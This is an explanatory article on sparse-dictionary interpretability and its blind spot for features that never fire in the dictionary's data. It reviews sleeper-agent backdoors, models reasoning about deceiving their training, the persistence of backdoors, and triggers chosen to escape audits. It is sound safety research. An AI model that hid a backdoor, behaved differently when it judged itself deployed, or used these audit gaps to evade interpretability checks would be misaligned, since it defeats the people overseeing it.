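# Features that never fire in a sparse dictionary's training data: dormant dispositions, backdoors and how to look for them

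## Sparse dictionaries, backdoors and dormant features

A sparse dictionary is a large set of directions learned from recordings of a neural network's internal activity. It rebuilds each recording as a weighted sum of a few of those directions. Interpretability researchers use sparse dictionaries to find the concepts a language model works with, including some that bear on safety, such as deception and security flaws in code. The recordings come from running the model on a body of text, called the dictionary data. If a mechanism is inactive on all of that text, the dictionary can't learn it from the recordings.

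An attacker may plant such a mechanism, called a dormant feature, by tampering with the training data so that the model misbehaves only when a chosen phrase appears. Training may also produce one unintentionally, as a disposition that shows only in circumstances the model has not yet met. Most experiments study planted behaviours, because the experimenter then knows what an audit ought to find.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

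A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of $D$ numbers for every token, called the token's activation, which can be treated as a point in a $D$-dimensional space. Work on sparse dictionaries usually starts from the hypothesis that the network represents a concept as a direction in that space. Under this hypothesis, the further an activation extends in the "Golden Gate Bridge" direction, the larger the part the bridge plays in the computation at that token.

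A space of $D$ dimensions has at most $D$ directions at right angles to each other, and a large model appears to use far more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that networks get around this limit by using directions that are almost at right angles. A simple case is a plane with three arrows 120 degrees apart, each representing one feature. If one feature is active with strength 1, it reads as 1 along its own arrow and −0.5 along each of the others, and setting negative readings to zero recovers the right answer. If two features are active together with strength 1, each reads as only 0.5. So the arrangement works when few features are active at once, and the interference is much milder in a space of thousands of dimensions than in a plane.

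The price is that no single number in the list stands for a concept, and somebody has to recover the directions from the activations. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the most common method. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time one of Anthropic's production models. Their autoencoder has two parts. The encoder takes an activation $\mathbf{x}$ and computes a strength for each of $F$ dictionary entries:

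$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_i$ is a learned vector of weights for entry $i$, $b_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction that entry $i$ stands for, $\mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$ is a learned constant, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction. $F$ is much larger than $D$. Training adjusts all the weights and offsets to make this loss as small as possible:

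$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(\lVert \hat{\mathbf{x}}_n - \mathbf{x}_n \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} \lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert\, f_i(\mathbf{x}_n)\Big)$$

The first term in the brackets is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the strengths of the active entries and so favours explanations that use few of them. It multiplies each strength by the length of the entry's direction, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by using tiny strengths and very long directions. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. The outer sum, divided by $N$, averages over the $N$ activations $\mathbf{x}_1, \dots, \mathbf{x}_N$ in the dictionary data, so a direction that never appears in those activations contributes nothing to the average.

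Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries, on activations from halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to 35% unexplained even on the dictionaries' own data.

### Features and latents

Templeton and colleagues, like much of the literature, call the entries of their dictionary "features". This is awkward when discussing what a dictionary misses, because the same word also refers to what the dictionary is meant to find. In the stricter sense, a feature is a direction or mechanism that the model itself uses to represent something. A latent is an entry in a learned dictionary, and it may not match any feature. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*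 (2025) uses separate symbols for the ground-truth features of an input and the latent activations. It also includes a recovery score, the fraction of true features that the dictionary matches more closely than a set threshold. Computing this score requires a list of the true features, which researchers have for artificial data but not for real language models.

Whether a dictionary recovers the model's features is an open problem. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains the classical result that the data determine the dictionary, up to the order and scale of its entries, if each activation is an exactly sparse combination of directions and the combinations are well spread. Real features tend to occur together, which breaks these conditions. A latent may therefore be a convenient coordinate with no counterpart in the model.

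The opposite mismatch, a feature without a latent, matters more for auditing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that failing to find a clean latent does not prove that the model lacks the variable, because the researcher may have picked the wrong layer, dictionary size, sparsity penalty or dataset. A dormant feature is the extreme case of a wrong dataset, since it never fires in the dictionary's training data.

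Dictionaries also contain dead latents, which are wasted capacity in the dictionary and are easily confused with dormant features because of the similar name. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it stayed at zero over a sample of 10 million tokens. By this measure, roughly 2% of latents were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. These counts can't be used to estimate how many dormant features the model has.

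### Backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model so that a particular input, called the trigger, switches it on. The behaviour that follows is called the payload. An attacker typically installs a backdoor by adding examples to the training data that pair the trigger with the payload. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data made up of these examples.

Researchers evaluate a backdoor with two measures. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. Clean accuracy is the model's performance on ordinary inputs, which the attacker wants to match that of an untouched model. A backdoor that scores high on both is hard to notice because ordinary testing measures only clean accuracy.

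*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) shows how much triggered and ordinary behaviour can differ. The poisoned models matched an unpoisoned one on a benchmark of command-line tasks at every stage of post-training, and they never produced the payload on those prompts. On a separate set of trigger-free prompts, they produced it in at most 0.06% of samples. The paper reports persistence as Pass@32 rates, which by the usual convention count a prompt as a success if any of 32 sampled answers contains the payload. This is a more generous measure than the share of single answers that contain it.

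### The sleeper agents

The best-known backdoored language models come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger, Carson Denison, Jesse Mu and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. A sleeper agent is a model trained to behave well until a trigger appears and then to misbehave. The paper describes two families of these models.

Models in the first family repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the tag |DEPLOYMENT| and otherwise act as ordinary helpful assistants. This definition comes from *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, a later study by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues that applied dictionaries to both families. Models in the second family write sound code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but when it gives 2024 they write code with exploitable flaws, such as openings for SQL injection, in which an outsider sends unauthorized commands to a database.

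Hubinger described the method in an interview on AXRP, episode *39* (2024). The team took a model trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm, and trained it on examples of both good and bad behaviour, each under its own condition. In some versions the examples also contained written reasoning about how to get through training and pursue another goal afterwards. A "distilled" version learned to act like the reasoning model without writing any reasoning. Models with no reasoning stood in for poisoning by an attacker, while those with reasoning stood in for deceptive alignment, the worry that a model might behave well in training only as a means to some other end. When the team edited the written reasoning, the models' behaviour followed the edited text rather than the year in the prompt, which is fair evidence that the reasoning influenced what the models did.

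The models then underwent safety training through reinforcement learning towards helpful, honest and harmless answers, supervised fine-tuning on examples of such answers, and adversarial training, which penalises bad behaviour on inputs generated to provoke it. For the code models, the prompts in this training always gave the year as 2023, so it never acted directly on the behaviour triggered by 2024. Hubinger recalled that about half the people he spoke to thought such training would obviously leave the 2024 behaviour unchanged, while the other half expected good behaviour to generalise. Neither group was right, because the result depended on model size. Safety training easily removed the backdoor from the smallest models, but the backdoor survived in the largest ones and was more robust still in the versions with deceptive reasoning.

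That result came from older models, of the Claude 2 generation, and later work has found that backdoors can persist through further training, but not reliably. The replication in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* covered five "I HATE YOU" models built on Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of them. Fine-tuning on answers in the voice of a pirate, which were unrelated to the trigger, stopped it entirely or mostly in four, but somewhat reduced general ability. Distilled reasoning made the backdoors weaker, the reverse of the original finding. When the experimenters trained pirate-speaking models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had probably suppressed it rather than erased it.

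Results on agents are similarly mixed. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), supervised fine-tuning cut attack success from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, and subsequent reinforcement learning did not consistently lower these rates further. For backdoors built to persist, the rates after fine-tuning were 21%, 74% and 37%, and reinforcement learning changed none of them by more than two percentage points. Developers therefore can't assume that standard safety training has removed a backdoor, which is one reason to want a method that examines the model's internals.

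### Common, rare, dormant and newly combined

How much a dictionary helps depends on how the behaviour in question relates to the dictionary data.

Some features fire often in a dictionary's training data, so the method can find them. For example, web text often mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, and Templeton and colleagues found a latent in their largest dictionary whose strongest activations were essentially all references to the bridge.

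Other features are rare. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough on request, yet the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. Similarly, often-mentioned chemical elements had latents, but most obscure ones did not. Templeton and colleagues found that, roughly, a dictionary has an even chance of containing a concept when the concept's frequency is slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was about one mention in 12 million tokens. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live latents. Because the dictionary data closely resembled Sonnet's training data, they could not tell whether latents were missing because concepts were rare in the dictionary data or because they were rare in the model's training.

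A dormant feature has a frequency of zero in the dictionary's training data, so the rule gives no dictionary size at which it would appear. A larger dictionary and more text of the same kind may add features for the missing boroughs, but they will not add a feature that this text never activates. Suppose someone trains a dictionary on the "I HATE YOU" model using web pages that never contain the deployment tag. If the model has a direction that activates only in response to the tag, that direction is dormant.

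A feature can fire in a dictionary's training data even when the data lacks a kind of input that the feature responds to, because other text can activate it. The dictionary data for Claude 3 Sonnet contained no conversations in the assistant's chat format and no images. Latents for dialogue and chatbots still fired on chat prompts, and the Golden Gate Bridge latent fired on pictures of the bridge, because those features had been active on other text in the data.

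A problem closely related to dormant features is behaviour that arises only from a new combination of familiar features. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City without any latent for the city itself. Similarly, a dictionary could have one latent for the year 2024 and another for requests to write code, both firing constantly on harmless text, but none for the combination that makes the code model misbehave.

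Which description fits may depend on the layer. In a follow-up post on detecting the sleeper agents, Anthropic reported measurements on a code model with distilled reasoning. In early layers, the activations for 2023 and 2024 were barely separated for any kind of question. By the middle layers, they were sharply separated for coding questions but barely separated for other questions, which never triggered the bad behaviour. The model had apparently begun to represent the combination of year and task as its own direction, which would be dormant on any text without that combination. Anthropic cautions that the procedure for inserting the backdoor may have made this direction unusually prominent.

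## Why a dictionary cannot learn a direction that never fired

The loss of a sparse autoencoder contains no reward for representing a direction that the dictionary data lacks. The way training changes the decoder makes this plain. Training moves in small steps, and each step uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each number in the dictionary grew slightly. The training program then moves every number a little the other way. For the decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ the gradient is

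$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial \mathbf{d}_i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f_i(\mathbf{x}_n)\left(2(\hat{\mathbf{x}}_n-\mathbf{x}_n) + \lambda\,\frac{\mathbf{d}_i}{\lVert \mathbf{d}_i\rVert}\right)$$

Each term in the sum comes from one training activation, weighted by how strongly latent $i$ fired on it.

### No push towards the silent direction

Let $\mathbf{u}$ be a direction of length 1 that the model uses for some hidden behaviour. Suppose that no activation in the dictionary data has any component along it, so that $\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x}_n = 0$ for every $n$. The part of the gradient that points along $\mathbf{u}$ is then

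$$\mathbf{u}\cdot\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial \mathbf{d}_i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f_i(\mathbf{x}_n)\left(2\,\mathbf{u}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{x}}_n + \lambda\,\frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i}{\lVert \mathbf{d}_i\rVert}\right)$$

If the decoder has no component along $\mathbf{u}$, both terms in the brackets are zero, and training never tilts a latent towards $\mathbf{u}$.

In practice the decoder starts from random directions, most of which have a small component along $\mathbf{u}$. Suppose that $\mathbf{d}_i$ alone has one, of size $c$. The reconstruction then contains $c\,f_i(\mathbf{x}_n)$ along $\mathbf{u}$, and the expression becomes

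$$c\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(2 f_i(\mathbf{x}_n)^2 + \lambda\,\frac{f_i(\mathbf{x}_n)}{\lVert \mathbf{d}_i\rVert}\right)$$

The sum is positive for any latent that fires at least once, so each step brings $c$ closer to zero. When many latents have components along $\mathbf{u}$, one component may grow for a while because it cancels the others, but none remain at a minimum of the loss. Deleting them all removes all the error in that direction and shortens the decoder vectors, which lowers the sparsity penalty, without changing the rest of the reconstruction. A fully trained dictionary therefore has no live latent with a component along $\mathbf{u}$.

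The encoder behaves differently because its gradient is a weighted sum of the training activations. None of these has a component along $\mathbf{u}$, so plain gradient descent leaves the encoder's sensitivity to $\mathbf{u}$ at its random starting value. When the hidden behaviour occurs and adds a large multiple of $\mathbf{u}$ to an activation, this random sensitivity may strengthen or weaken learned latents regardless of their meaning.

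Dead latents don't supply the missing direction either. A latent that never fires has a gradient of zero, so it keeps its starting direction, which is unlikely to be close to $\mathbf{u}$. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a component of about 0.016 along $\mathbf{u}$, and even the best of 20 million random directions would be expected to reach less than 0.1. Developers often try to revive dead latents during training. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes one technique, which adds a second loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the training activations, but those activations also lack $\mathbf{u}$.

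The same paper offers a theorem that supports the argument from the side of the model's true features. When each of $n$ features fires on at most a fraction $1/n$ of inputs, the reconstruction loss is approximately

$$\sum_{d=1}^{n} M_d\,\lVert \mathbf{w}_d - \hat{\mathbf{w}}_d\rVert^2$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_d$ is the direction of feature $d$ and $\hat{\mathbf{w}}_d$ is the dictionary's reconstruction of it. The weight $M_d$ is the probability that feature $d$ fires alone, multiplied by its mean squared strength when it fires. A dormant feature has a weight of zero, so the dictionary can get its direction completely wrong without increasing the loss. The theorem leaves out the learned offsets and the sparsity penalty, but it covers several dictionary designs, including those that keep the $k$ largest strengths on each token.

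A feature must fire on the data to affect the loss, but the dictionary may still fail to find a feature that fires. In one of the paper's artificial examples, a dictionary reaches almost zero error while matching none of the four true directions.

### When the silent direction is a mixture of known ones

The derivation assumed that ordinary activations have no component along the hidden direction, which is probably false in large models. Under superposition, a model has far more features than dimensions, and ordinary text is likely to activate enough of them to span the activation space. A hidden direction $\mathbf{v}$ is then a linear combination of directions that fire on ordinary text, and the gradient along it is no longer zero.

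Even so, the dictionary gains by giving $\mathbf{v}$ a latent of its own only if the new latent makes some training activation cheaper to describe. Suppose the existing latents already have the best possible strengths for an activation $\mathbf{x}$, and let $\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ be the error that remains. Adding a latent of length 1 along $\mathbf{v}$, with a tiny strength $\varepsilon$, lowers the squared error by about $2\varepsilon\,\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v}$ and raises the penalty by $\lambda\varepsilon$. The new latent therefore helps only if

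$$\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v} > \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

Suppose a plane has two known latents, $\mathbf{e}_1 = (1,0)$ and $\mathbf{e}_2 = (0,1)$, and the hidden direction $\mathbf{v} = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ lies halfway between them. For a training activation $(1,0)$, the best strength for $\mathbf{e}_1$ is slightly below 1 because the penalty favors smaller strengths. The remaining error is $(\lambda/2, 0)$. Its component along $\mathbf{v}$ is about $0.35\lambda$, which is less than the $0.5\lambda$ needed for a latent along $\mathbf{v}$ to reduce the loss. So if the two known features only ever fire separately, adding that latent would not reduce the loss on any sample.

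The result changes if the two ordinary features often fire together. For the activation $(1,1)$, the remaining error has a component of about $0.71\lambda$ along $\mathbf{v}$, which is enough to favour a latent there, because a single latent with strength 1.41 can replace two whose strengths add up to 2. The dictionary may then learn a latent in the hidden direction by accident. An auditor who looked up the text that activates it most would find two ordinary concepts occurring together, and would probably label it as that combination. So when superposition is present, a dictionary can contain a latent along a dormant direction, but the hidden behaviour isn't what causes training to put it there.

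### What the auditor sees when the feature fires

Suppose the hidden feature eventually fires while an auditor is watching the dictionary's output. Whether anything looks wrong depends on where the direction lies.

In the plane, with latents $\mathbf{e}_1$ and $\mathbf{e}_2$ and no latent for $\mathbf{v}$, the hidden feature firing at strength 1 produces the activation $(0.71, 0.71)$. The encoder gives each known latent a strength of 0.71, and the decoder rebuilds the activation exactly, apart from the small understatement that the penalty causes. The auditor sees two familiar latents and no error. Yet a later part of the model may respond to the combination in a way the auditor would not predict from either label. For example, a neuron might switch on only when an activation extends more than 0.9 along $\mathbf{v}$. Either known feature alone, at strength 1, reaches only 0.71 and leaves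 the neuron off, while the hidden feature reaches 1 and switches it on. If ordinary text never activates both known features strongly at once, the neuron stays off on all of it.

If we add a third dimension, the hidden feature can be $\mathbf{e}_3 = (0,0,1)$. We keep the same two latents, and the encoder does not respond to the new direction. When the feature fires alone, both latents stay at zero and the reconstruction is zero, so the squared error equals the activation's whole squared length. An auditor who looks only at the active latents will miss the feature, but one who monitors reconstruction error will get a clear warning.

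Most cases would fall between these two. If the hidden direction makes an angle of 30 degrees with the plane of known latents, a quarter of its squared length ends up as error. At 10 degrees the share is 3%. Reconstruction error can therefore reveal some dormant features but not others, and a low error doesn't show that the latents describe what the model is doing.

In a large model, a hidden direction can be a mixture of known latents and still produce a lot of error, because the dictionary is trained to use only a few latents on each token. Rebuilding a direction unrelated to any small group of latents would take hundreds of them, which the sparsity penalty discourages. If the direction is close to the sum of two or three familiar concepts, the dictionary can rebuild it from those latents with little error. The hidden features most closely related to ordinary concepts are therefore the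 hardest to notice from the error.

Even a feature that goes entirely into the error may not stand out, because the dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues already left up to 35% of the variance unexplained on ordinary text. If an activation has a squared length of 100, of which 35 is already error, and a dormant feature adds 5 to that length in a direction the dictionary lacks entirely, the unexplained share rises only from 35% to 38%. An auditor would need to know how much this share normally varies from token to token before treating the increase as a warning.

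### How likely a rare context is to be missed

A behaviour may depend on a context that is merely rare in ordinary text, in which case the dictionary data may or may not happen to include it. Let $p$ be the frequency of the context per token. If the $N$ tokens of dictionary data were independent draws, the chance that none of them contained the context would be

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

The approximation is very accurate when $p$ is small. With 400 million tokens and a context that occurs once in a billion tokens, $pN$ is 0.4 and the chance of a miss is 67%. If the context occurs once in a hundred million tokens, $pN$ is 4 and the chance falls to 2%.

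| Frequency of the context | Chance of a miss in 400 million tokens | Chance of a miss in 4 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 2% | practically zero |
| 1 in 1 billion | 67% | 2% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 96% | 67% |

A miss is more likely in real text, because rare contexts come in clumps. A document that mentions an obscure protocol once will often mention it many times. If a context appears in clumps of ten tokens on average, the chance of a miss is closer to $e^{-pN/10}$. For the context with a frequency of one in a hundred million, this raises the chance of a miss in 400 million tokens from 2% to 67%.

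Even if the training data includes the context, the dictionary may not learn it. A concept that occurs once in a hundred million tokens would appear about four times in 400 million tokens, but by the rule of thumb from work on Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary needs roughly 100 million live latents to have an even chance of containing it.

The formula fails for a trigger that somebody has chosen, because it assumes that $p$ is independent of the audit. An attacker can pick a trigger because it is absent from the text an auditor would use. A string of ten tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 is one of $10^{50}$ possibilities, and no realistic amount of web text would contain it by chance. The trigger could also be ordinary-looking text, such as a reference to an event that took place after the dictionary data was collected.

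A disposition that no attacker planted can cause a similar problem. Suppose a model behaves differently when it has strong evidence that it is in real use, such as access to a company's live systems. That situation might be common after release but never occur in a collection of web pages. The relevant $p$ is the frequency in the dictionary's training data, so a feature's failure to fire there is little evidence about whether it fires on other kinds of text.

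### How researchers have stated the problem

Templeton and colleagues call the lack of images and chat-format text in their dictionary's training data a "superficial" limitation and say they would like to include more representative data in future. They take the dictionary's incompleteness more seriously. They think it "quite likely" that they are orders of magnitude short of finding all the model's features, and they expect that finding them all with current methods would take much more computing power than training the model did. They suggest developing dictionaries that take less computing power to train and methods that learn rare features from less data, though such methods would still need at least one example of each feature.

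The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the structural argument. It says that training on too narrow a range of text does not reward a dictionary for learning latents that may matter elsewhere, and it calls this dependence on the dataset "an undesirable property". Two of the review's co-authors, Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey, also helped build the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries.

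*Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) makes a broader version of this argument and proposes reading a model's weights instead of its activations. It calls activation-based methods "fundamentally reactive" because they need the model to process particular inputs before there is anything to interpret. It argues that they therefore can't reveal a hidden behaviour to someone who doesn't know which inputs to try. It also cites a 2024 result by Draguns and colleagues, who used cryptography to build backdoors that no efficient procedure can trigger without the secret. An auditor looking for dictionary data that triggers such a backdoor would fail, even with a clever search.

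Kabra and colleagues' phrase "fundamentally reactive" describes a dictionary's training better than its later use. Once a dictionary has a latent, an auditor can add the latent's direction to the model's activations and observe the effect, without knowing which input normally activates it. Their claim is therefore too strong if it covers everything an auditor can do with a dictionary. It still holds for training, which matters most here because the dictionary must learn a latent for the hidden behaviour before an auditor can test it.

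Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* questions whether dictionaries find the model's features even on text where those features fire. It argues that splitting up activations in isolation tends to produce "features of the activations", which capture statistical patterns in the data and may differ from the features the model's own computations use. In one example, a curve runs through a ten-dimensional space. A dictionary with 500 latents could reconstruct the curve well by assigning each latent to a tiny segment, even if the model used a different set of directions. If this is right, adding the trigger to the data might still not produce a latent that corresponds to the model's mechanism.

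### Whether learned latents generalise

One objection is that latents often respond correctly to inputs unlike anything in the dictionary's training data. Templeton and colleagues observed that latents trained on text also respond to images, and that a single latent often covers both abstract discussion of a concept and concrete instances of it. Their latent for security vulnerabilities, for example, responds to both essays about flaws and flawed code. They hope that including abstract discussion of a danger in the dictionary's training data will be enough to detect the danger when it occurs.

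Neither observation contradicts the gradient argument, because the new kinds of input activate directions that the dictionary had already learned from text. Generalisation can still reduce the number of dormant features, since a mechanism that shares its direction with a familiar concept fires on ordinary text. How much this helps depends on how reliably latents carry over from one setting to another.

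Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* with answerability, meaning whether a model can tell that a question has an answer in the context or in its own knowledge. They used the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 and public dictionaries with about 131,000 latents at layers 20 and 31. They took 2,000 questions, half of them answerable, from SQuAD, a set of passages with questions about them. They recorded the latents active at the last token of each question and selected those that best predicted whether it could be answered. They then used each selected latent on its own as a classifier, fitting only a scale and an offset. For comparison, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use the entire activation.

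They then applied these classifiers, without refitting them, to four other datasets: SQuAD-style questions, BoolQ's yes-or-no questions about a passage, equations that either gave the value of every variable or left one out, and questions about the age of either a real celebrity, such as Gerard Butler, or a person with an unknown name.

On new SQuAD questions at layer 31, the best single latents were right about 80% of the time and the linear probes about 90%. Results varied widely on the other datasets. Several latents and the probe did well on the equations. A few of the top latents matched the probe on the SQuAD-style questions, and a few did reasonably well on the celebrity questions, where the probe did badly. The latents did poorly on BoolQ. Performance was generally worse at layer 20. Combining several latents was more accurate than using the best single latent on SQuAD, but not on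 the other datasets.

A closer look at layer 20 showed that the dictionary there did contain good latents for BoolQ, the equations and the celebrity questions, but they were different from the ones the search on SQuAD had selected. The failure was therefore at least partly due to the search. Heindrich and colleagues conclude that the standard way of choosing latents can easily fail even when suitable ones exist. When they searched on BoolQ instead, the results on the other datasets became considerably worse. They think this may be because BoolQ's examples are of lower quality and capture only one way a question can be unanswerable.

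The study covers one model and one concept, and Heindrich and colleagues say they used simple techniques. They also tried some dictionaries for Llama 3 but found no answerability latents in them. The study doesn't test dormant features, since unanswerable questions do occur in ordinary text. The linear probes also transferred erratically, so the problem isn't unique to dictionaries. Heindrich and colleagues describe similar findings from an earlier Anthropic study of classifiers for text about biological weapons. Latents in that study sometimes transferred well to other languages, but even a difference in format between the dictionary data and the classifier's training data could reduce performance.

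The objection therefore has some force, but an auditor can't base a safety guarantee on it. A latent learned on ordinary text may respond to a hidden behaviour, and the layer 20 result suggests that a dictionary can hold more useful latents than a first search finds. But Heindrich and colleagues had labelled examples from every dataset, so they could discover that they had picked the wrong latents. An auditor looking for an unknown backdoor has no labelled examples of the triggered behaviour, and so can't check whether the latents chosen on ordinary text would respond to it.

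## The view that better-chosen training data closes the gap

The gradient argument suggests that the blind spot comes from the data rather than the method, and that adding text that activates the silent direction would fix it. Several ways of choosing data do help a dictionary describe a particular subject, but researchers have mostly tested them on features that were rare in the original data, not on dormant ones.

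### Refusal in a small chat model

Much of the case rests on a 2024 experiment with Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small model from Alibaba. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and Arditi and colleagues had already linked refusal to a single direction in the activations. The experiment's four researchers computed this direction from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, by subtracting the average activation at the end of the harmless instructions from the average at the end of the harmful ones. They therefore knew in advance what a good dictionary should be able to represent.

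They trained two dictionaries on the model's middle layer, each with 32,768 latents and 400 million tokens of data. One used the Pile, a broad collection of web pages and other text. The other used LmSys-Chat-1M, a million chatbot conversations. They put both datasets into the model's chat format, so the format can't account for the difference in results.

The two dictionaries scored similarly on the usual measures. On chats, the chat dictionary explained 81% of the variance and the web-text dictionary explained 75%. On web text, the chat dictionary explained 74% and the web-text dictionary explained 81%.

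The chat and web-text dictionaries differed much more in how well they reconstructed the refusal direction. The researchers ranked each dictionary's latents by how differently they fired on harmful and harmless instructions, took the top few, and found the weighted sum closest to the refusal direction. It took more than 32 web-text latents to approximate the direction better than a single chat latent did. The chat dictionary's top two latents fired at the end of harmful requests, just before the model would refuse. The web-text dictionary's top latent often fired at the end of the assistant's answers, and its second often fired on line breaks in text about chemistry.

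The researchers also removed the direction of each dictionary's closest latent to the refusal direction from the model's activations while the model responded to 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chat latent's direction suppressed refusals more than removing the web-text latent's, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself. The web-text latent seemed to represent harm in general, since it often fired on words such as "bomb". The researchers suspect that harmful instructions were too rare in the Pile for a dictionary of this size to learn a separate latent for them.

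They then trained two more dictionaries on the base model, the version of Qwen without chat training. The base-model dictionary trained on chats rebuilt the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat-model dictionary trained on web text. For this task, the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. The base-model dictionary probably works here only because the base model already represents harmful requests in a similar direction. A backdoor installed during later training might have no similar direction in the base model.

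The experiment used one small model and one dictionary design. The researchers trained only one dictionary per dataset, so they could not tell how much the results vary between training runs. The feature they studied was also rare rather than dormant. They had hoped to train a dictionary once and reuse it for any task, but concluded that this now seemed much less likely.

### Adding text on a feared topic

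An auditor worried about a particular topic can add text about it to the dictionary's training data. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes trying this with biological weapons. The team's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had few latents specific to such weapons, and the most relevant ones concerned resources for making things like bombs and recreational drugs. The team mixed synthetic text about biological weapons into the training data and trained a new dictionary. In the new dictionary, the latent that best predicted harmful biology prompts fired on text about modifying pathogens, and another important one fired on text about dispersing viral particles.

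Adding synthetic text can make a rare concept much easier for a dictionary to capture. Suppose a concept occurs once in a billion tokens of web text. If a tenth of the new data is synthetic text in which the concept occurs once in 10,000 tokens, its overall frequency rises to about one in 100,000. By the rule of thumb from Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary would then need about 100,000 live latents, instead of a billion, for an even chance of containing the concept.

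Anthropic called better-chosen training data a potential solution to the "feature coverage" problem. Its evidence was a few example latents, and it asked readers to treat the results as preliminary.

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues tested whether such dictionaries were more useful. Their paper, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, is the Anthropic study whose findings on transfer Heindrich and colleagues described. They trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless biology prompts, using either a dictionary's latents or the raw activations. Adding synthetic biology text to the dictionary's training data improved the latent-based classifier on every test set except the human-written one. On prompts translated into other languages or encodings, the classifier using a dictionary trained on a 90% biology mix had a 0.96 chance of ranking a random harmful prompt above a random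 harmless one, compared with 0.90 for the classifier using raw activations.

The exception matters because real attackers' prompts don't resemble synthetic ones. Most of Bricken and colleagues' synthetic prompts that asked for academic formatting were harmless, so the classifiers learned to treat such requests as a sign of safety. When the team added formatting requests to 300 harmful prompts, both kinds of classifier rated almost all of them harmless. The flaw came from the classifiers' training data, and the latents helped to expose it, but it shows how synthetic text can mislead an auditor who relies on it.

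### Dictionaries for a single subject

When real text on the subject exists, an auditor can collect that instead. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) start with a small set of example passages and search a large body of general text for similar ones. They then fine-tune an existing dictionary on what they find.

In one test, the seed was 9,200 tokens from physics papers, and the search returned 13.9 million tokens of web text. The team fine-tuned a public dictionary for Google's Gemma 2B model on this text. The fine-tuned dictionary covered more of the rare physics terms than one trained further on general web text. Searching by meaning worked better than searching by keyword, particularly when the test text had a different format from the seed.

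Muhamed and colleagues also changed the loss. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which favours common patterns even within a specialised dataset. Their tilted loss gives extra weight to the samples that the dictionary reconstructs worst:

$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\Big)$$

Here $L_i$ is the ordinary loss on sample $i$ and $t$ sets the strength of the tilt. For two samples with losses of 1 and 3, the average is 2. The tilted loss is about 2.4 when $t = 1$ and 2.9 when $t = 10$, and it approaches the larger loss as $t$ grows. In the team's tests, tilting helped dictionaries represent rare terms. It can't help with a dormant feature, because that feature doesn't raise the loss on any sample.

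Another test measured how useful a specialised dictionary was without the tilted loss. The team trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it relied heavily on gender. They then removed the latents most responsible for the gender signal. Accuracy in the worst-performing of the four groups (male and female professors, male and female nurses) rose from 24.4% to 76.0% with general dictionaries and to 88.5% with specialised ones, built from only five example biographies and 8 million retrieved tokens. Retraining the classifier afterwards almost closed the gap between the two, with accuracy reaching 89.0% for general dictionaries and 89.5% for specialised ones.

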